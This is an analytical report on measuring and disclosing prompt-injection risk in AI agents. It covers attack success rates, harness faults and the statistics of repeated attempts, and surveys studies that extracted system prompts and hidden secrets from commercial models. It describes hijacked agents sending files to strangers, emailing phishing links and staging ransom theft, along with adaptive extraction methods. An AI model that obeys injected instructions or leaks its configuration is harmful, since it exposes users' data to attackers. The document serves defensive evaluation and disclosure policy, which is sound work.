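| AI Act, Article 73 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Affected product, to authorities and later the public | Not specified | Not specified | Fixes and protective steps | General nature of the exploit, to authorities |

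## Can readers judge a security claim without the configuration?

Most of these schemes would let a buyer identify the product behind the firm's 12%, but not how the testers had set it up. This omission matters because the set-up can change the result. Several testers have changed one condition while keeping most others the same, and the attack success rate sometimes rose or fell by a factor of ten or more.

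### Attacks tuned to the model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, is an early demonstration. CAISI tested agents running the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the hardest models to hijack. It used ETH Zurich's AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary job, and the agent finds instructions for a harmful one in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful job.

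CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding harmful tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often obeyed these instructions too.

They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace jobs and measured success on the rest, so a high rate couldn't come from fitting an attack to the test jobs. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

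The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team hadn't used to develop them. A report could therefore describe an agent and its tools in full and still mislead a buyer by leaving out whether anyone had tuned the attacks to the model.

Newer models show the same effect. Gray Swan's stronger attacker raised the coding rate for Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's September 2026 system card reported a rise from 2.68% to 90.93%, so the change of attacker reversed the ranking of the two models.

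The same system card also reports a far lower figure for Fable 5.1. When Gray Swan ran a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios in the test. An advertisement could truthfully quote either 0.1% or 57%, and a buyer who saw only one figure would not know that the other existed.

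### What 12 successes in 100 can support

Luck also affects the email assistant's 12%. The range of about 7% to 20% given earlier comes from the Wilson formula, which works well with small counts:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.12), *n* is the number of attempts (100), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The midpoint is 13.4% and the margin is 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. The midpoint is above 12% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%, which stops the interval from falling below zero.

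The interval treats the 100 emails as a random sample of those an attacker might send, but the firm's testers wrote them, and a more skilled team might have written better ones. No interval of this kind around CAISI's 11% would have come close to 81%.

An attacker can also send more than one email. If each independently has a 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 12% gives 52% and 89%.

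This calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose 12 of the firm's emails always work and the other 88 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it ten times still has only a 12% chance, while one who sends ten different emails has a 74% chance. Customers may also differ. If half the law firms have turned off sending and the other half face a 24% chance per email, the average is still 12%, but ten attempts succeed at only 47% of firms. An attacker's chances may also rise as they learn from failures, or fall if they set off an alarm.

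Real measurements depart from the formula in this way. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The formula was therefore fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because almost no attack worked in some of the scenarios. VentureBeat reported that the success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, and reached 57.1% by the 200th with them.

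When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five harmful jobs, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always have succeeded, and the rate would have been close to 100%. The average also combined very different jobs. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The agent ran a malicious script more often than the average, but it seldom completed the theft of large amounts of data. A buyer of the email assistant would want to know whether the 12 unrequested messages contained client files or just a greeting.

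### Tools, safeguards and settings

Anthropic publishes separate rates for agents that write code, operate a graphical interface or browse the web. The figures below for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from its July 2026 card, and those for Fable 5.1 from its September card. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's "thinking" turned on, a setting that lets it reason in writing before it acts.

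| Surface | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 7.03% | 0.56% | 9.26% |
| Coding | Injection scanners | 2.09% | 0.18% | 2.05% |
| Graphical interface | Off | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| Graphical interface | Injection scanners | 5.11% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Off | 31.5% | 3.70% | 2.64% |
| Browser | Scanners and a check on tool calls | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

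Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks about equally badly in coding and on the graphical interface. The scanners stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in coding, but less than a third on the graphical interface. In the browser, the fuller set of safeguards stopped nearly all of them. The rows come from different tests, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of the tools. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or interface scenario but only ten at each browser scenario, and Anthropic used 129 browser scenarios in July and 110 in September.

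Anthropic measured the browser rates without safeguards by turning off the scanners in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The scanners always run in the version available to users, so these rates don't describe a product anyone can get. They are useful to researchers studying how the model behaves on its own, but could badly mislead a buyer who didn't know the scanners were off.

Readers sometimes need to know which version of the safeguards was on, because vendors update them separately from the model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

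The same setting can raise an agent's attack success rate in one environment and lower it in another. When Anthropic turned thinking off for Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. Readers who don't know the setting therefore can't correct for it by assuming that more reasoning makes an agent safer.

Fable 5.1's high coding rate in the table comes entirely from attacks that succeeded against an older model, Opus 4.8. The product includes a classifier that looks for requests related to cyberattacks and passes them to Opus 4.8. During the coding test it passed on so many that, by Anthropic's count, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

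That comparison could be unfair to Opus 4.8, since the classifier may have sent it the requests with the most dangerous attacks, but another pair of results supports it. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the strictest misuse safeguards, and in July its coding rate was 0.45%. In September, Fable 5 scored 9.70% with the classifier on, and Opus 4.8 served 99% of its requests. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model seems to have made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. A report that listed "Fable 5.1" as the model version would have named the product correctly but not the model that handled most of the requests.

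There is much less evidence on the effect of the system prompt alone. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction, for example, came from changing the prompt and the harness together. Anthropic tested the same model without a system prompt and in its consumer app, which adds a default prompt. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations without the prompt and 94% with it. In conversations about elections, the figures were 90% and 88%, well within the margin of error. Neither test involved prompt injection, but they show that a prompt can change one behaviour a great deal and barely affect another. The email assistant's 900-word prompt may therefore have affected its 12% result.

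### Mistakes in the harness

Earlier examples showed that one model can score very differently in two working harnesses. A harness can also be faulty, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (September 2026) measured how much such faults can distort a result. It audited an existing prompt injection benchmark and found four defects, none of which produced a number that looked wrong.

First, most attacks never reached the agent. The harness inserted an attack only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four fixed phrases. The field didn't match in 39 of 43 scenarios, so the harness ran them with its default content but still counted each one as an attempted attack.

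The scoring rule was also too crude. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required the same tool. An email assistant could therefore count as hijacked for sending a reply its user had asked for. The paper scored 258 recorded runs with this rule and with one that checked what the agent had done with the tool. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the first rule and 1.2% under the second.

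A third defect raised the measured rate of false rejections from 6.7% to 10.3%. When the simulated environment lacked a file that the user's task required, the benchmark counted this as the defence blocking a legitimate request. The fourth defect was that the benchmark saved only percentages and no record of individual runs, so nobody reading its reports could have discovered the other three.

The faulty harness gave an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model read the injected text in 41 of them. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 43 attempts extends to 8.2% and nobody had tuned the attacks to the model.

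A low rate can also mean that the agent can't do anything. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed to make a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks. It probably couldn't have forwarded anyone's files, so the paper treats its security as unmeasurable.

To spot these defects, readers needed to know how many attacks had reached the agent and what counted as a success, which they couldn't have learned from the system prompt or the exact model version. The testers could have stated the attack count and the success criterion in a sentence or two without revealing any attack. But a tester who doesn't know that the harness is faulty will describe it as working, which is a good reason for someone outside the team to see the code and logs, even if the public doesn't.

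Under the paper's staged release, the harness is public but the attack suites and detailed results are not yet. Outsiders can already check whether the scoring rule makes sense, but they need the recorded runs to recompute the 1.2% figure. This order suits a paper about measurement, because most of what readers need to examine is in the code. The paper gives no date for the second stage, and until then readers have to take its main figures on trust.

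### Why a complete report still goes out of date

Suppose the firm publishes everything, including all 100 emails, and another team repeats the test six months later. Only four of the emails work. The firm may have made a mistake, the assistant may have improved, or the difference may be partly luck.

The simplest change is a new model. Without safeguards, the success rate in Anthropic's browser test fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. New models also come out quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures for Fable 5.1 already describe the previous version. A firm that recorded the exact release could at least explain why the results differ.

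Even recording the release doesn't fully identify what was tested, because a hosted model runs on the vendor's servers alongside software that the vendor can change without renaming the model. For example, Opus 5's coding rate without injection scanners was 0.56% in the July card and 2.68% in the September card. The September test included the classifier that passes requests to older models, and Opus 4.8 served 57% of them. A reader who knew only the model's name and the number of attempts couldn't explain the nearly fivefold increase.

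Even professional testers can miss a change in a model's default settings. Gray Swan ran some tests for Anthropic that it labelled "without thinking", but Anthropic's newer models had thinking on unless a customer explicitly turned it off. As a result, the July card gave Opus 5 nearly the same rate on the graphical interface with thinking (0.54%) as supposedly without it (0.39%). The corrected figures in September were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Other changes between the two tests may explain some of the difference, but anyone who had turned thinking off because of the July figures had relied on a test that was run with thinking on.

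A customer who left the setting alone could also have been affected. The agent would have begun to behave differently even though the customer's code and system prompt had not changed.

Testers can limit the problem by giving the dates of the test, setting every option explicitly, and recording which model answered each request, where the vendor reveals it. They could also run the same attacks on an open-weight model that they keep on their own machines. If the attacks work as well on that model six months later but the product's result is different, the product has probably changed, not the test. Even with these precautions, no one can rerun the original test after a vendor has withdrawn the old model or replaced a scanner. The firm's 12% then applies only to the product as it was when tested, however much of the configuration the firm published.

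### What readers need, and what only a second tester needs

A buyer who wants to understand the 12% needs much less than a researcher who wants to reproduce it. For the email assistant, the two lists look roughly like this:

| Part of the test | To interpret the rate | Also needed to rerun it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many emails the firm sent, how many reached the model, how many worked | Nothing more |
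| Attacks | Kinds of email, what the testers knew, whether they revised failures | Full text of all 100 emails |
| Success | The rule, the harm done, any judge's error rate | Scoring code and any judge's prompt |
| Model | Exact release, settings, test dates, any fallback to another model | Access to the same release |
| Tools and permissions | What the assistant can do, and when it needs approval | Full tool definitions and harness code |
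| Safeguards | Which were on, and their version or date | Access to the same safeguards |
| System prompt | What it tells the assistant about outside content and approvals | All 900 words |

A published evaluation has to give the model's exact release and settings, but these take up only a line or two. For most of the rest, a specific description can be enough. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for describing attacks. It sorts prompt injections by nine properties, such as whether the message comes from a source the system trusts, whether the attack is split across several messages, and whether it tries to alter the agent's memory. Classifying an attack requires the injected instruction, the user's task and facts about the system that outsiders can observe or read in its documentation, but not the system prompt.

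When they applied this scheme to nine benchmarks, they found that most covered only a small part of the range, so a low success rate may be weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The firm could use the same categories to state that its 100 emails all came from strangers and each contained a complete attack. A law firm would then know that the 12% doesn't cover emails from a colleague's hijacked account, which matters because this assistant writes to past correspondents without asking.

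The system prompt is the hardest item to replace with a description, because one sentence in it may matter more than the rest. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added language to its consumer app's prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, which partly corrected the behaviour. Readers can see what the addition was meant to do from Anthropic's one-line description. But if the firm overlooked a sentence like that when summarising the assistant's prompt, readers couldn't tell that it was missing.

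The firm could reduce this risk by running the 100 emails again without the system prompt and publishing both rates. If 13 emails work without the prompt, its exact wording probably has little effect on the result, and a short description is enough. If 40 work, the prompt is blocking many of the attacks, and readers have reason to want the full text or the judgement of someone who has read it. In that case, the assistant's security also depends partly on wording the operator may be trying to keep secret.

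## Do withheld prompts and settings stay secret?

Keeping that wording out of a report protects the assistant only if attackers can't get it some other way. Anyone who can chat with the assistant can try to make it repeat its system prompt. An attacker can subscribe and question their own copy, without access to a law firm's mailbox. The maker probably gives every customer the same 900-word prompt, so the attacker would miss only the instructions that a law firm had added for itself.

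Studies measuring how often such attempts work report results ranging from complete failure to success on every model tested, partly because they define success differently.

### Consistent answers and true prompts

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the highest extraction rate. They had an AI agent question 41 commercial models and adapt its approach to their replies, and they judged the extraction successful on all 41. It took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open-weight models and 1.3 for the six retrained community versions.

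The team couldn't see most of the real prompts, so it compared the models' answers with one another. Software scored how close the answers were in meaning, first between repeated attempts with the same approach and then between different approaches. The team counted a success if the two scores averaged at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Open-weight models often have no system prompt until someone running them adds one, so a stable list of rules might describe a model's training instead of hidden instructions. The team rated 68% of the answers as weak, meaning that they contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. Another 29% included specific rules, and only Grok reproduced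 actual prompt text.

The method did better than this might suggest in the cases the team could check. The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. The text extracted from one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.94 against text that other people had recovered by reverse-engineering the installed software. In tests with known prompts, more consistent answers were also closer to the actual prompts, with a correlation of 0.94.

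These checks all involved models known to have a prompt, so they can't show that the other models had one. A high consistency score doesn't guarantee a close match either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.874 for consistency in the main test but only 0.600 for similarity in a later test with a known, unprotected prompt. The two tests used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

Even a loose paraphrase of the email assistant's prompt could help an attacker. It might reveal that the assistant ignores instructions in mail from strangers but trusts past correspondents, and the attacker could plan around that. A researcher rerunning the firm's test needs the exact wording, so withholding the prompt may hinder replication more than it hinders attacks.

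### A secret that either comes out or doesn't

In a newer study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get the code. The attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply, which avoided the problem of judging paraphrases.

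The team took its 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. The team got the code from 296 models (82%), never got it from another 50, and couldn't test the remaining 17. It counted a model as leaking if any attempt succeeded, so an attacker who tries only once should expect a lower rate.

Of the models tested, 50 did not reveal the code, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and other leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked it and Opus 5 did not, but newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all leaked it. In a later round of about 2,700 conversations, aimed mainly at the models that had resisted, the agent obtained the code from only one more model.

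This is the best evidence that some current models can keep a secret under sustained questioning. It doesn't show that they would protect a whole system prompt, because an attack would count as failed if the model refused to repeat the code but described all its other instructions. The 296 captures are limited evidence too, because, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, the code had no meaning, and a model that leaked it might guard a password or a patient's records more carefully.

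### Custom GPTs

The email assistant is a finished product, unlike most of the models in these two studies. Custom GPTs are a closer comparison. They are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, tools and files and offer to others.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested the most popular GPTs in OpenAI's store. The sample size, inferred from the reported percentages, was 96. A basic request made 80.2% of them output their instructions. The study then tried 12 stronger attacks on the 19 that had resisted, and the most effective attack worked on 16.

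Wu and colleagues also asked for details of the GPTs' tools and uploaded files, including 40 custom tools and 24 files, and every attempt succeeded. Companies that publish a system prompt may leave out the tool definitions, but an attacker can apparently get those just as easily. However, they counted an attempt as successful if the GPT produced the material as instructed, which doesn't prove that every line was genuine.

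Larger samples give similar rates. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to prompt extraction. They don't report how much of a prompt had to be extracted for a GPT to count as vulnerable. Wu and colleagues cite another study that found nearly 90% of system prompts exposed among the 10,000 most popular GPT apps. Many custom GPTs probably come from individuals who gave little thought to secrecy, so a company that tries to protect its prompt might do better.

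### Telling a model to keep its prompt secret

Adding a line that tells the model not to reveal its instructions gave little protection when Zheng and colleagues tested it on four leading models with known prompts. The average similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt fell only 6%, from 0.719 without the line to 0.676 with it, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly. A much longer warning that described the kinds of attack to expect lowered the average to 0.587.

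*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) had reported much better protection for GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded between 29% and 80% of the time without a defence, depending on the attack and the set of prompts, and none succeeded once the team added protective instructions. With the same defence on Gemma-2, a small open model, 65% to 75% of attacks still worked.

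The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was at least 0.9, so they would have counted most text with a similarity of 0.719 as a failure. They also used the same three attacks before and after adding the defence, while the agent in *Just Ask* could change its approach when a model refused. Protective instructions may therefore stop some models from copying out their prompts for an attacker who doesn't adapt, but a persistent attacker may still learn roughly what the prompts contain.

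A filter on the model's replies has a similar weakness. Das and colleagues tested one that blocks any reply containing the prompt or a long passage from it. The filter cut the attacks' success rate to 2% or less on GPT-4.1 and to 21% or less on Gemma-2. But it looks for matching words, so it would probably miss paraphrases, which are mostly what *Just Ask* obtained.

### Prompts that anyone can read

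Some products' system prompts are already public, so there is no secret to protect. xAI has published Grok's on GitHub. Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, though not always with the descriptions of the apps' tools. Open-source agents have to include their prompts in the code that users download. Examples include Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are command-line coding agents, and the four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked.

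Other prompts are public against their owners' wishes. Claude Code's source code has leaked, but its prompts could already be recovered from the installed software. Claude Code also disclosed 6,973 tokens (word fragments) of its instructions when Zheng and colleagues asked for them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe public collections of extracted prompts for Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, some with details of how the products use their tools.

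Leaving the prompt out of a report on one of these products adds almost no security. If the prompt is official, the tester can identify the published version. If it comes from an unofficial collection, readers can't be sure that the text is complete or current, so the tester would need the company to confirm it.

An official prompt may be only part of what the model reads. A company that builds on a model usually adds its own instructions, and the harness adds tool definitions, retrieved files and anything the agent has stored in memory. Someone who reruns a test with only the published prompt could get a different result and wrongly conclude that the first team made a mistake.

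### OWASP's advice to builders

Because system prompts leak easily, OWASP tells builders not to treat them as secrets or security controls. This advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Attackers who never see a prompt's exact wording can still work out many of its rules by using the product and watching how it responds.

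According to OWASP, the real danger is what builders put in the prompt or rely on it to do. Its example is a banking chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the prompt enforces the limit, an attacker who gets the model to ignore it can move more money, even without having read the prompt. Knowing the limit helps an attacker very little if the bank's own software checks every transfer. OWASP therefore advises builders to keep passwords and permission structures out of prompts and to enforce access rules with ordinary code outside the model.

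This is advice about design, and many products don't follow it. Like Kerckhoffs's principle, it doesn't require anyone to publish. If the security firm found a working password in the assistant's prompt, publishing the prompt would cause harm, so the firm should tell the maker first. If the prompt contained only instructions about tone and formatting, then by OWASP's reasoning the maker would have little security reason to hide it, though it might have commercial reasons.

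In August, OWASP (2026) released a new list of the top ten security risks for LLM applications. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the list no longer has an entry called "system prompt leakage", but "hidden context exposure" is eighth. The new name suggests a wider scope that may include tool definitions. That would fit what Wu and colleagues found when they asked custom GPTs about their tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains first.

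### Details the model can't repeat

Other parts of the configuration are harder to extract because the model never reads them. For example, questioning the assistant won't reveal the score at which the maker's scanner blocks an email.

| Detail | Does the model normally read it? | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Often the general content, sometimes the exact text |
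| Tool definitions | Yes | Often the names, functions and inputs |
| Permissions enforced by the harness | Not necessarily | Which actions go through on the outsider's own account |
| Scanner rules and thresholds | No | Which messages get through |
| Monitoring | No | Little, unless the maker visibly reacts |
| Sampling settings | No | A rough idea of how much the answers vary |

However, Zheng and colleagues found that some extracted prompts described rules against jailbreaks and what the product's content filters covered. If a developer explains its safeguards in the prompt, those explanations are as easy to extract as the rest of it.

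Attackers can also learn from the assistant's behaviour. A subscriber could discover within minutes that it writes to past correspondents without asking, so leaving that exemption out of a report would hide very little. Finding the scanner's exact threshold would take many test emails, and each one would give the maker a chance to notice and close the account. None of these studies measured how many emails it would take, but publishing a threshold would probably save an attacker more work than publishing a permission that every customer can see.

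All of this assumes the attacker can get an account. An agent that a company builds for its own staff might read mail from strangers but never reply to them. Wu and colleagues extracted tool details every time by placing instructions in another application that a custom GPT could read, but the answers appeared in the user's own chat. An outsider would also need a way to get them out of the company. Withholding the configuration of an internal agent therefore probably protects more than withholding that of a product anyone can buy.

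An attacker might be able to work out the exact model version, but asking the model is unreliable, as the 11 models that named the wrong developer show. The attacker could instead put the same questions to the product and to several known releases, then look for the closest match. Neighbouring versions sometimes behave differently, as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did when asked for the secret code, but one difference isn't enough to identify a release. The system prompt would change some of the answers, and a product that passes certain requests to a second model, as Fable 5.1 does, would give mixed results. These studies don't show how often an attacker could identify the right release under those conditions. For many products, the maker already advertises which model it uses, so only the dated release is unknown.

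## How much does disclosure help an attacker?

Even an attacker who learns the dated release may not succeed much more often because of it. Withholding a detail protects an agent's users only if attackers would struggle to get it elsewhere and would do better with it. A short formula combines the two conditions:

uplift = (1 − *q*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s*₁ is the attack success rate for attackers who know the detail, *s*₀ is the rate for attackers who don't, and *q* is the chance that an attacker would learn it without the publication.

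Suppose that knowing some detail of the email assistant raises an attacker's success rate from 12% to 16%, and that 80% of attackers would find it out for themselves. (These numbers are invented.) Before publication, the average success rate is 15.2%, because 80% of attackers succeed 16% of the time and the rest 12%. Publication raises the average to 16%, so the uplift is 0.8 points, compared with 4 points if no attacker would have found the detail alone. If only 10% would have found it, as might be true of an agent that a company runs for its own staff, the uplift is 3.6 points.

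This average combines attackers who benefit by very different amounts. People who can already get the assistant to repeat its system prompt gain almost nothing when the testers publish it. Most of the benefit goes to attackers with less skill or patience, and there may be many more of them.

The gain also depends on how many emails the attacker sends. If each email has an independent chance of working, an attacker who sends ten emails succeeds at least once against 72% of targets without the detail and 83% with it, a gap of about ten points. With 50 emails, the attacker nearly always succeeds either way, and the gap is under 0.2 points. The detail can therefore help an attacker with only a few tries much more than one who can keep trying.

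### Effort, numbers and time

Success rates don't show how much work an attack takes. An attacker needs about eight emails for each success at a 12% success rate and about six at 16%, which is a trivial saving. Copying one of the firm's 12 successful emails saves much more work, because the attacker never has to learn how to write one.

Lower effort can also bring in new attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, treat an attack on ordinary software as a business decision. In a slightly simplified form, the attacker's profit is

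*κ*(*ρs* − *c*) − *C*₀

where *κ* is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, *ρ* is the value of a success, *s* is the chance that each attack succeeds, *c* is the cost of each attempt, and *C*₀ is the cost of developing or obtaining a working attack. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is positive.

Suppose an attacker can send 1,000 emails for free, would succeed with 12% of them, and can sell each stolen mailbox for $5. The attack would bring in $600, so it isn't worthwhile if developing it costs $2,000. If the firm publishes its 12 emails, the development cost falls to almost nothing and the attack becomes worthwhile. Publication then leads to 120 more victims, but the uplift formula gives zero because the success rate is 12% either way.

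The effect of disclosure also depends on how soon the vendor makes a repair. With the 0.8-point uplift above, 10,000 attack emails sent before the repair would produce 1,520 successes without publication and 1,600 with it. But if publication leads the vendor to make the repair after 9,500 emails, the total is again 1,520, so publishing breaks even if the repair arrives 5% sooner. If publication also doubles the number of attack emails sent each day, the repair has to arrive in less than half the time to break even.

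This calculation assumes a repair that stops the attacks completely, so it overstates the case for disclosure when the flaw is prompt injection. It is better suited to permission faults.

### Does openness help both sides equally?

Opening a system to inspection helps both attackers and defenders find its weaknesses. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson sets out his 2002 theorem that these two effects cancel out exactly under standard assumptions about software testing.

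Testers find the most obvious bugs first. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next test exposes a bug is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. An attacker then makes progress *λ* times more slowly. But if the defenders also worked without the source code, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/*λ* hours with it, so they left more bugs behind. The attacker's chance per test is *K*/(*λ* × *t*/*λ*), or *K*/*t*, the same as if the code had not been hidden.

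Anderson's theorem assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it turns up. Anderson doesn't conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which assumptions to check.

Prompt injection badly fails the last of these conditions, because vendors can often only make an attack less likely to succeed. When defenders can't remove the weaknesses they find, openness helps them less but still helps attackers just as much. It is also doubtful that the weaknesses are independent, since some attacks work on many models. In Anderson's example of related weaknesses, banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had paid attention to the design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many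 more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Defenders are also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one bug. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and so will probably miss the one the attacker uses. Blocking known injections one at a time seems to put defenders at a similar disadvantage.

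Other departures from the theorem's ideal conditions favour openness. Anderson's team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. If secrecy removes the pressure on vendors to fix flaws, it harms defenders more than the theorem implies.

The legal scholar Peter Swire approaches the question from the other direction, by asking why software developers favour openness while armies favour secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

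| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military secrecy |

A working access token for the email assistant belongs in the military secrets category. The 12 emails belong in the information sharing category because they are as useful to the assistant's maker as to an attacker, and this is the hardest case to settle.

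Swire thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but it protects much less if intruders can return as often as they like and learn each time. Much software allows such easy, repeated probing. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a mailing-list post, quotes Swire's reply to the objection that anyone can attack a program as many times as they need. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the software runs on someone else's system. A hosted agent falls somewhere between the hidden trap and software that anyone can probe freely, because subscribers can probe it repeatedly but the maker can watch them.

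Both arguments were first made about conventional software and may not apply to AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps them prevent misuse. They think the answer depends on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would discover the knowledge independently (represented by *q*). They warn against assuming that disclosure favours defenders in AI just because it often does with software flaws.

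### What a name is worth

These theories don't give a value for *s*₁ − *s*₀. A few experiments have measured it for particular details.

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested an agent running GPT-4o in AgentDojo's simulated bank. While the agent carried out a customer's requests, injected messages told it to email the customer's personal data to a stranger. The researchers varied whether the messages named the customer and the model, and whether those names were correct.

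| Names in the injected message | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.69% | – |
| Wrong customer | 11.1% | −1.6 |
| Wrong model | 11.1% | −1.6 |
| Correct model | 14.25% | +1.6 |
| Correct customer | 15.8% | +3.1 |
| Both correct | 16.79% | +4.1 |

Knowing the customer's name helped attackers more than knowing the model's. No evaluation would publish the customer's name, and anyone who emails a lawyer probably knows it already. For an attacker who has the right customer name, adding the model's name raises the rate only from 15.8% to 16.79%.

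An attacker who isn't sure which model they are attacking can guess, but a wrong guess hurts the attack about as much as a right one helps it. Naming the model therefore helps on average only if the attacker is at least 50% sure which it is.

These differences may be due to chance. Most of the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 63, which would mean eight successes for the baseline and seven for each wrong guess. If so, the 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 7% to 23% and contains every figure in the table. AgentDojo reported a similar pattern in 2024, with correct names slightly raising the attack's success rate and wrong ones lowering it. That makes the direction of the effect more believable, though both results come from models that companies have long since replaced.

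The experiment also tested only one use of the model's name, putting it in the message. An attacker who knows which model an assistant runs on can practise on the same model in private. In CAISI's hijacking test, attacks tuned to one model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for older attacks, which suggests that practice could help far more than addressing the model correctly. But CAISI's testers also spent more effort than the people who wrote the older attacks, so the 70-point increase can't be attributed to knowing the model alone.

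### Knowing the defence or trying harder

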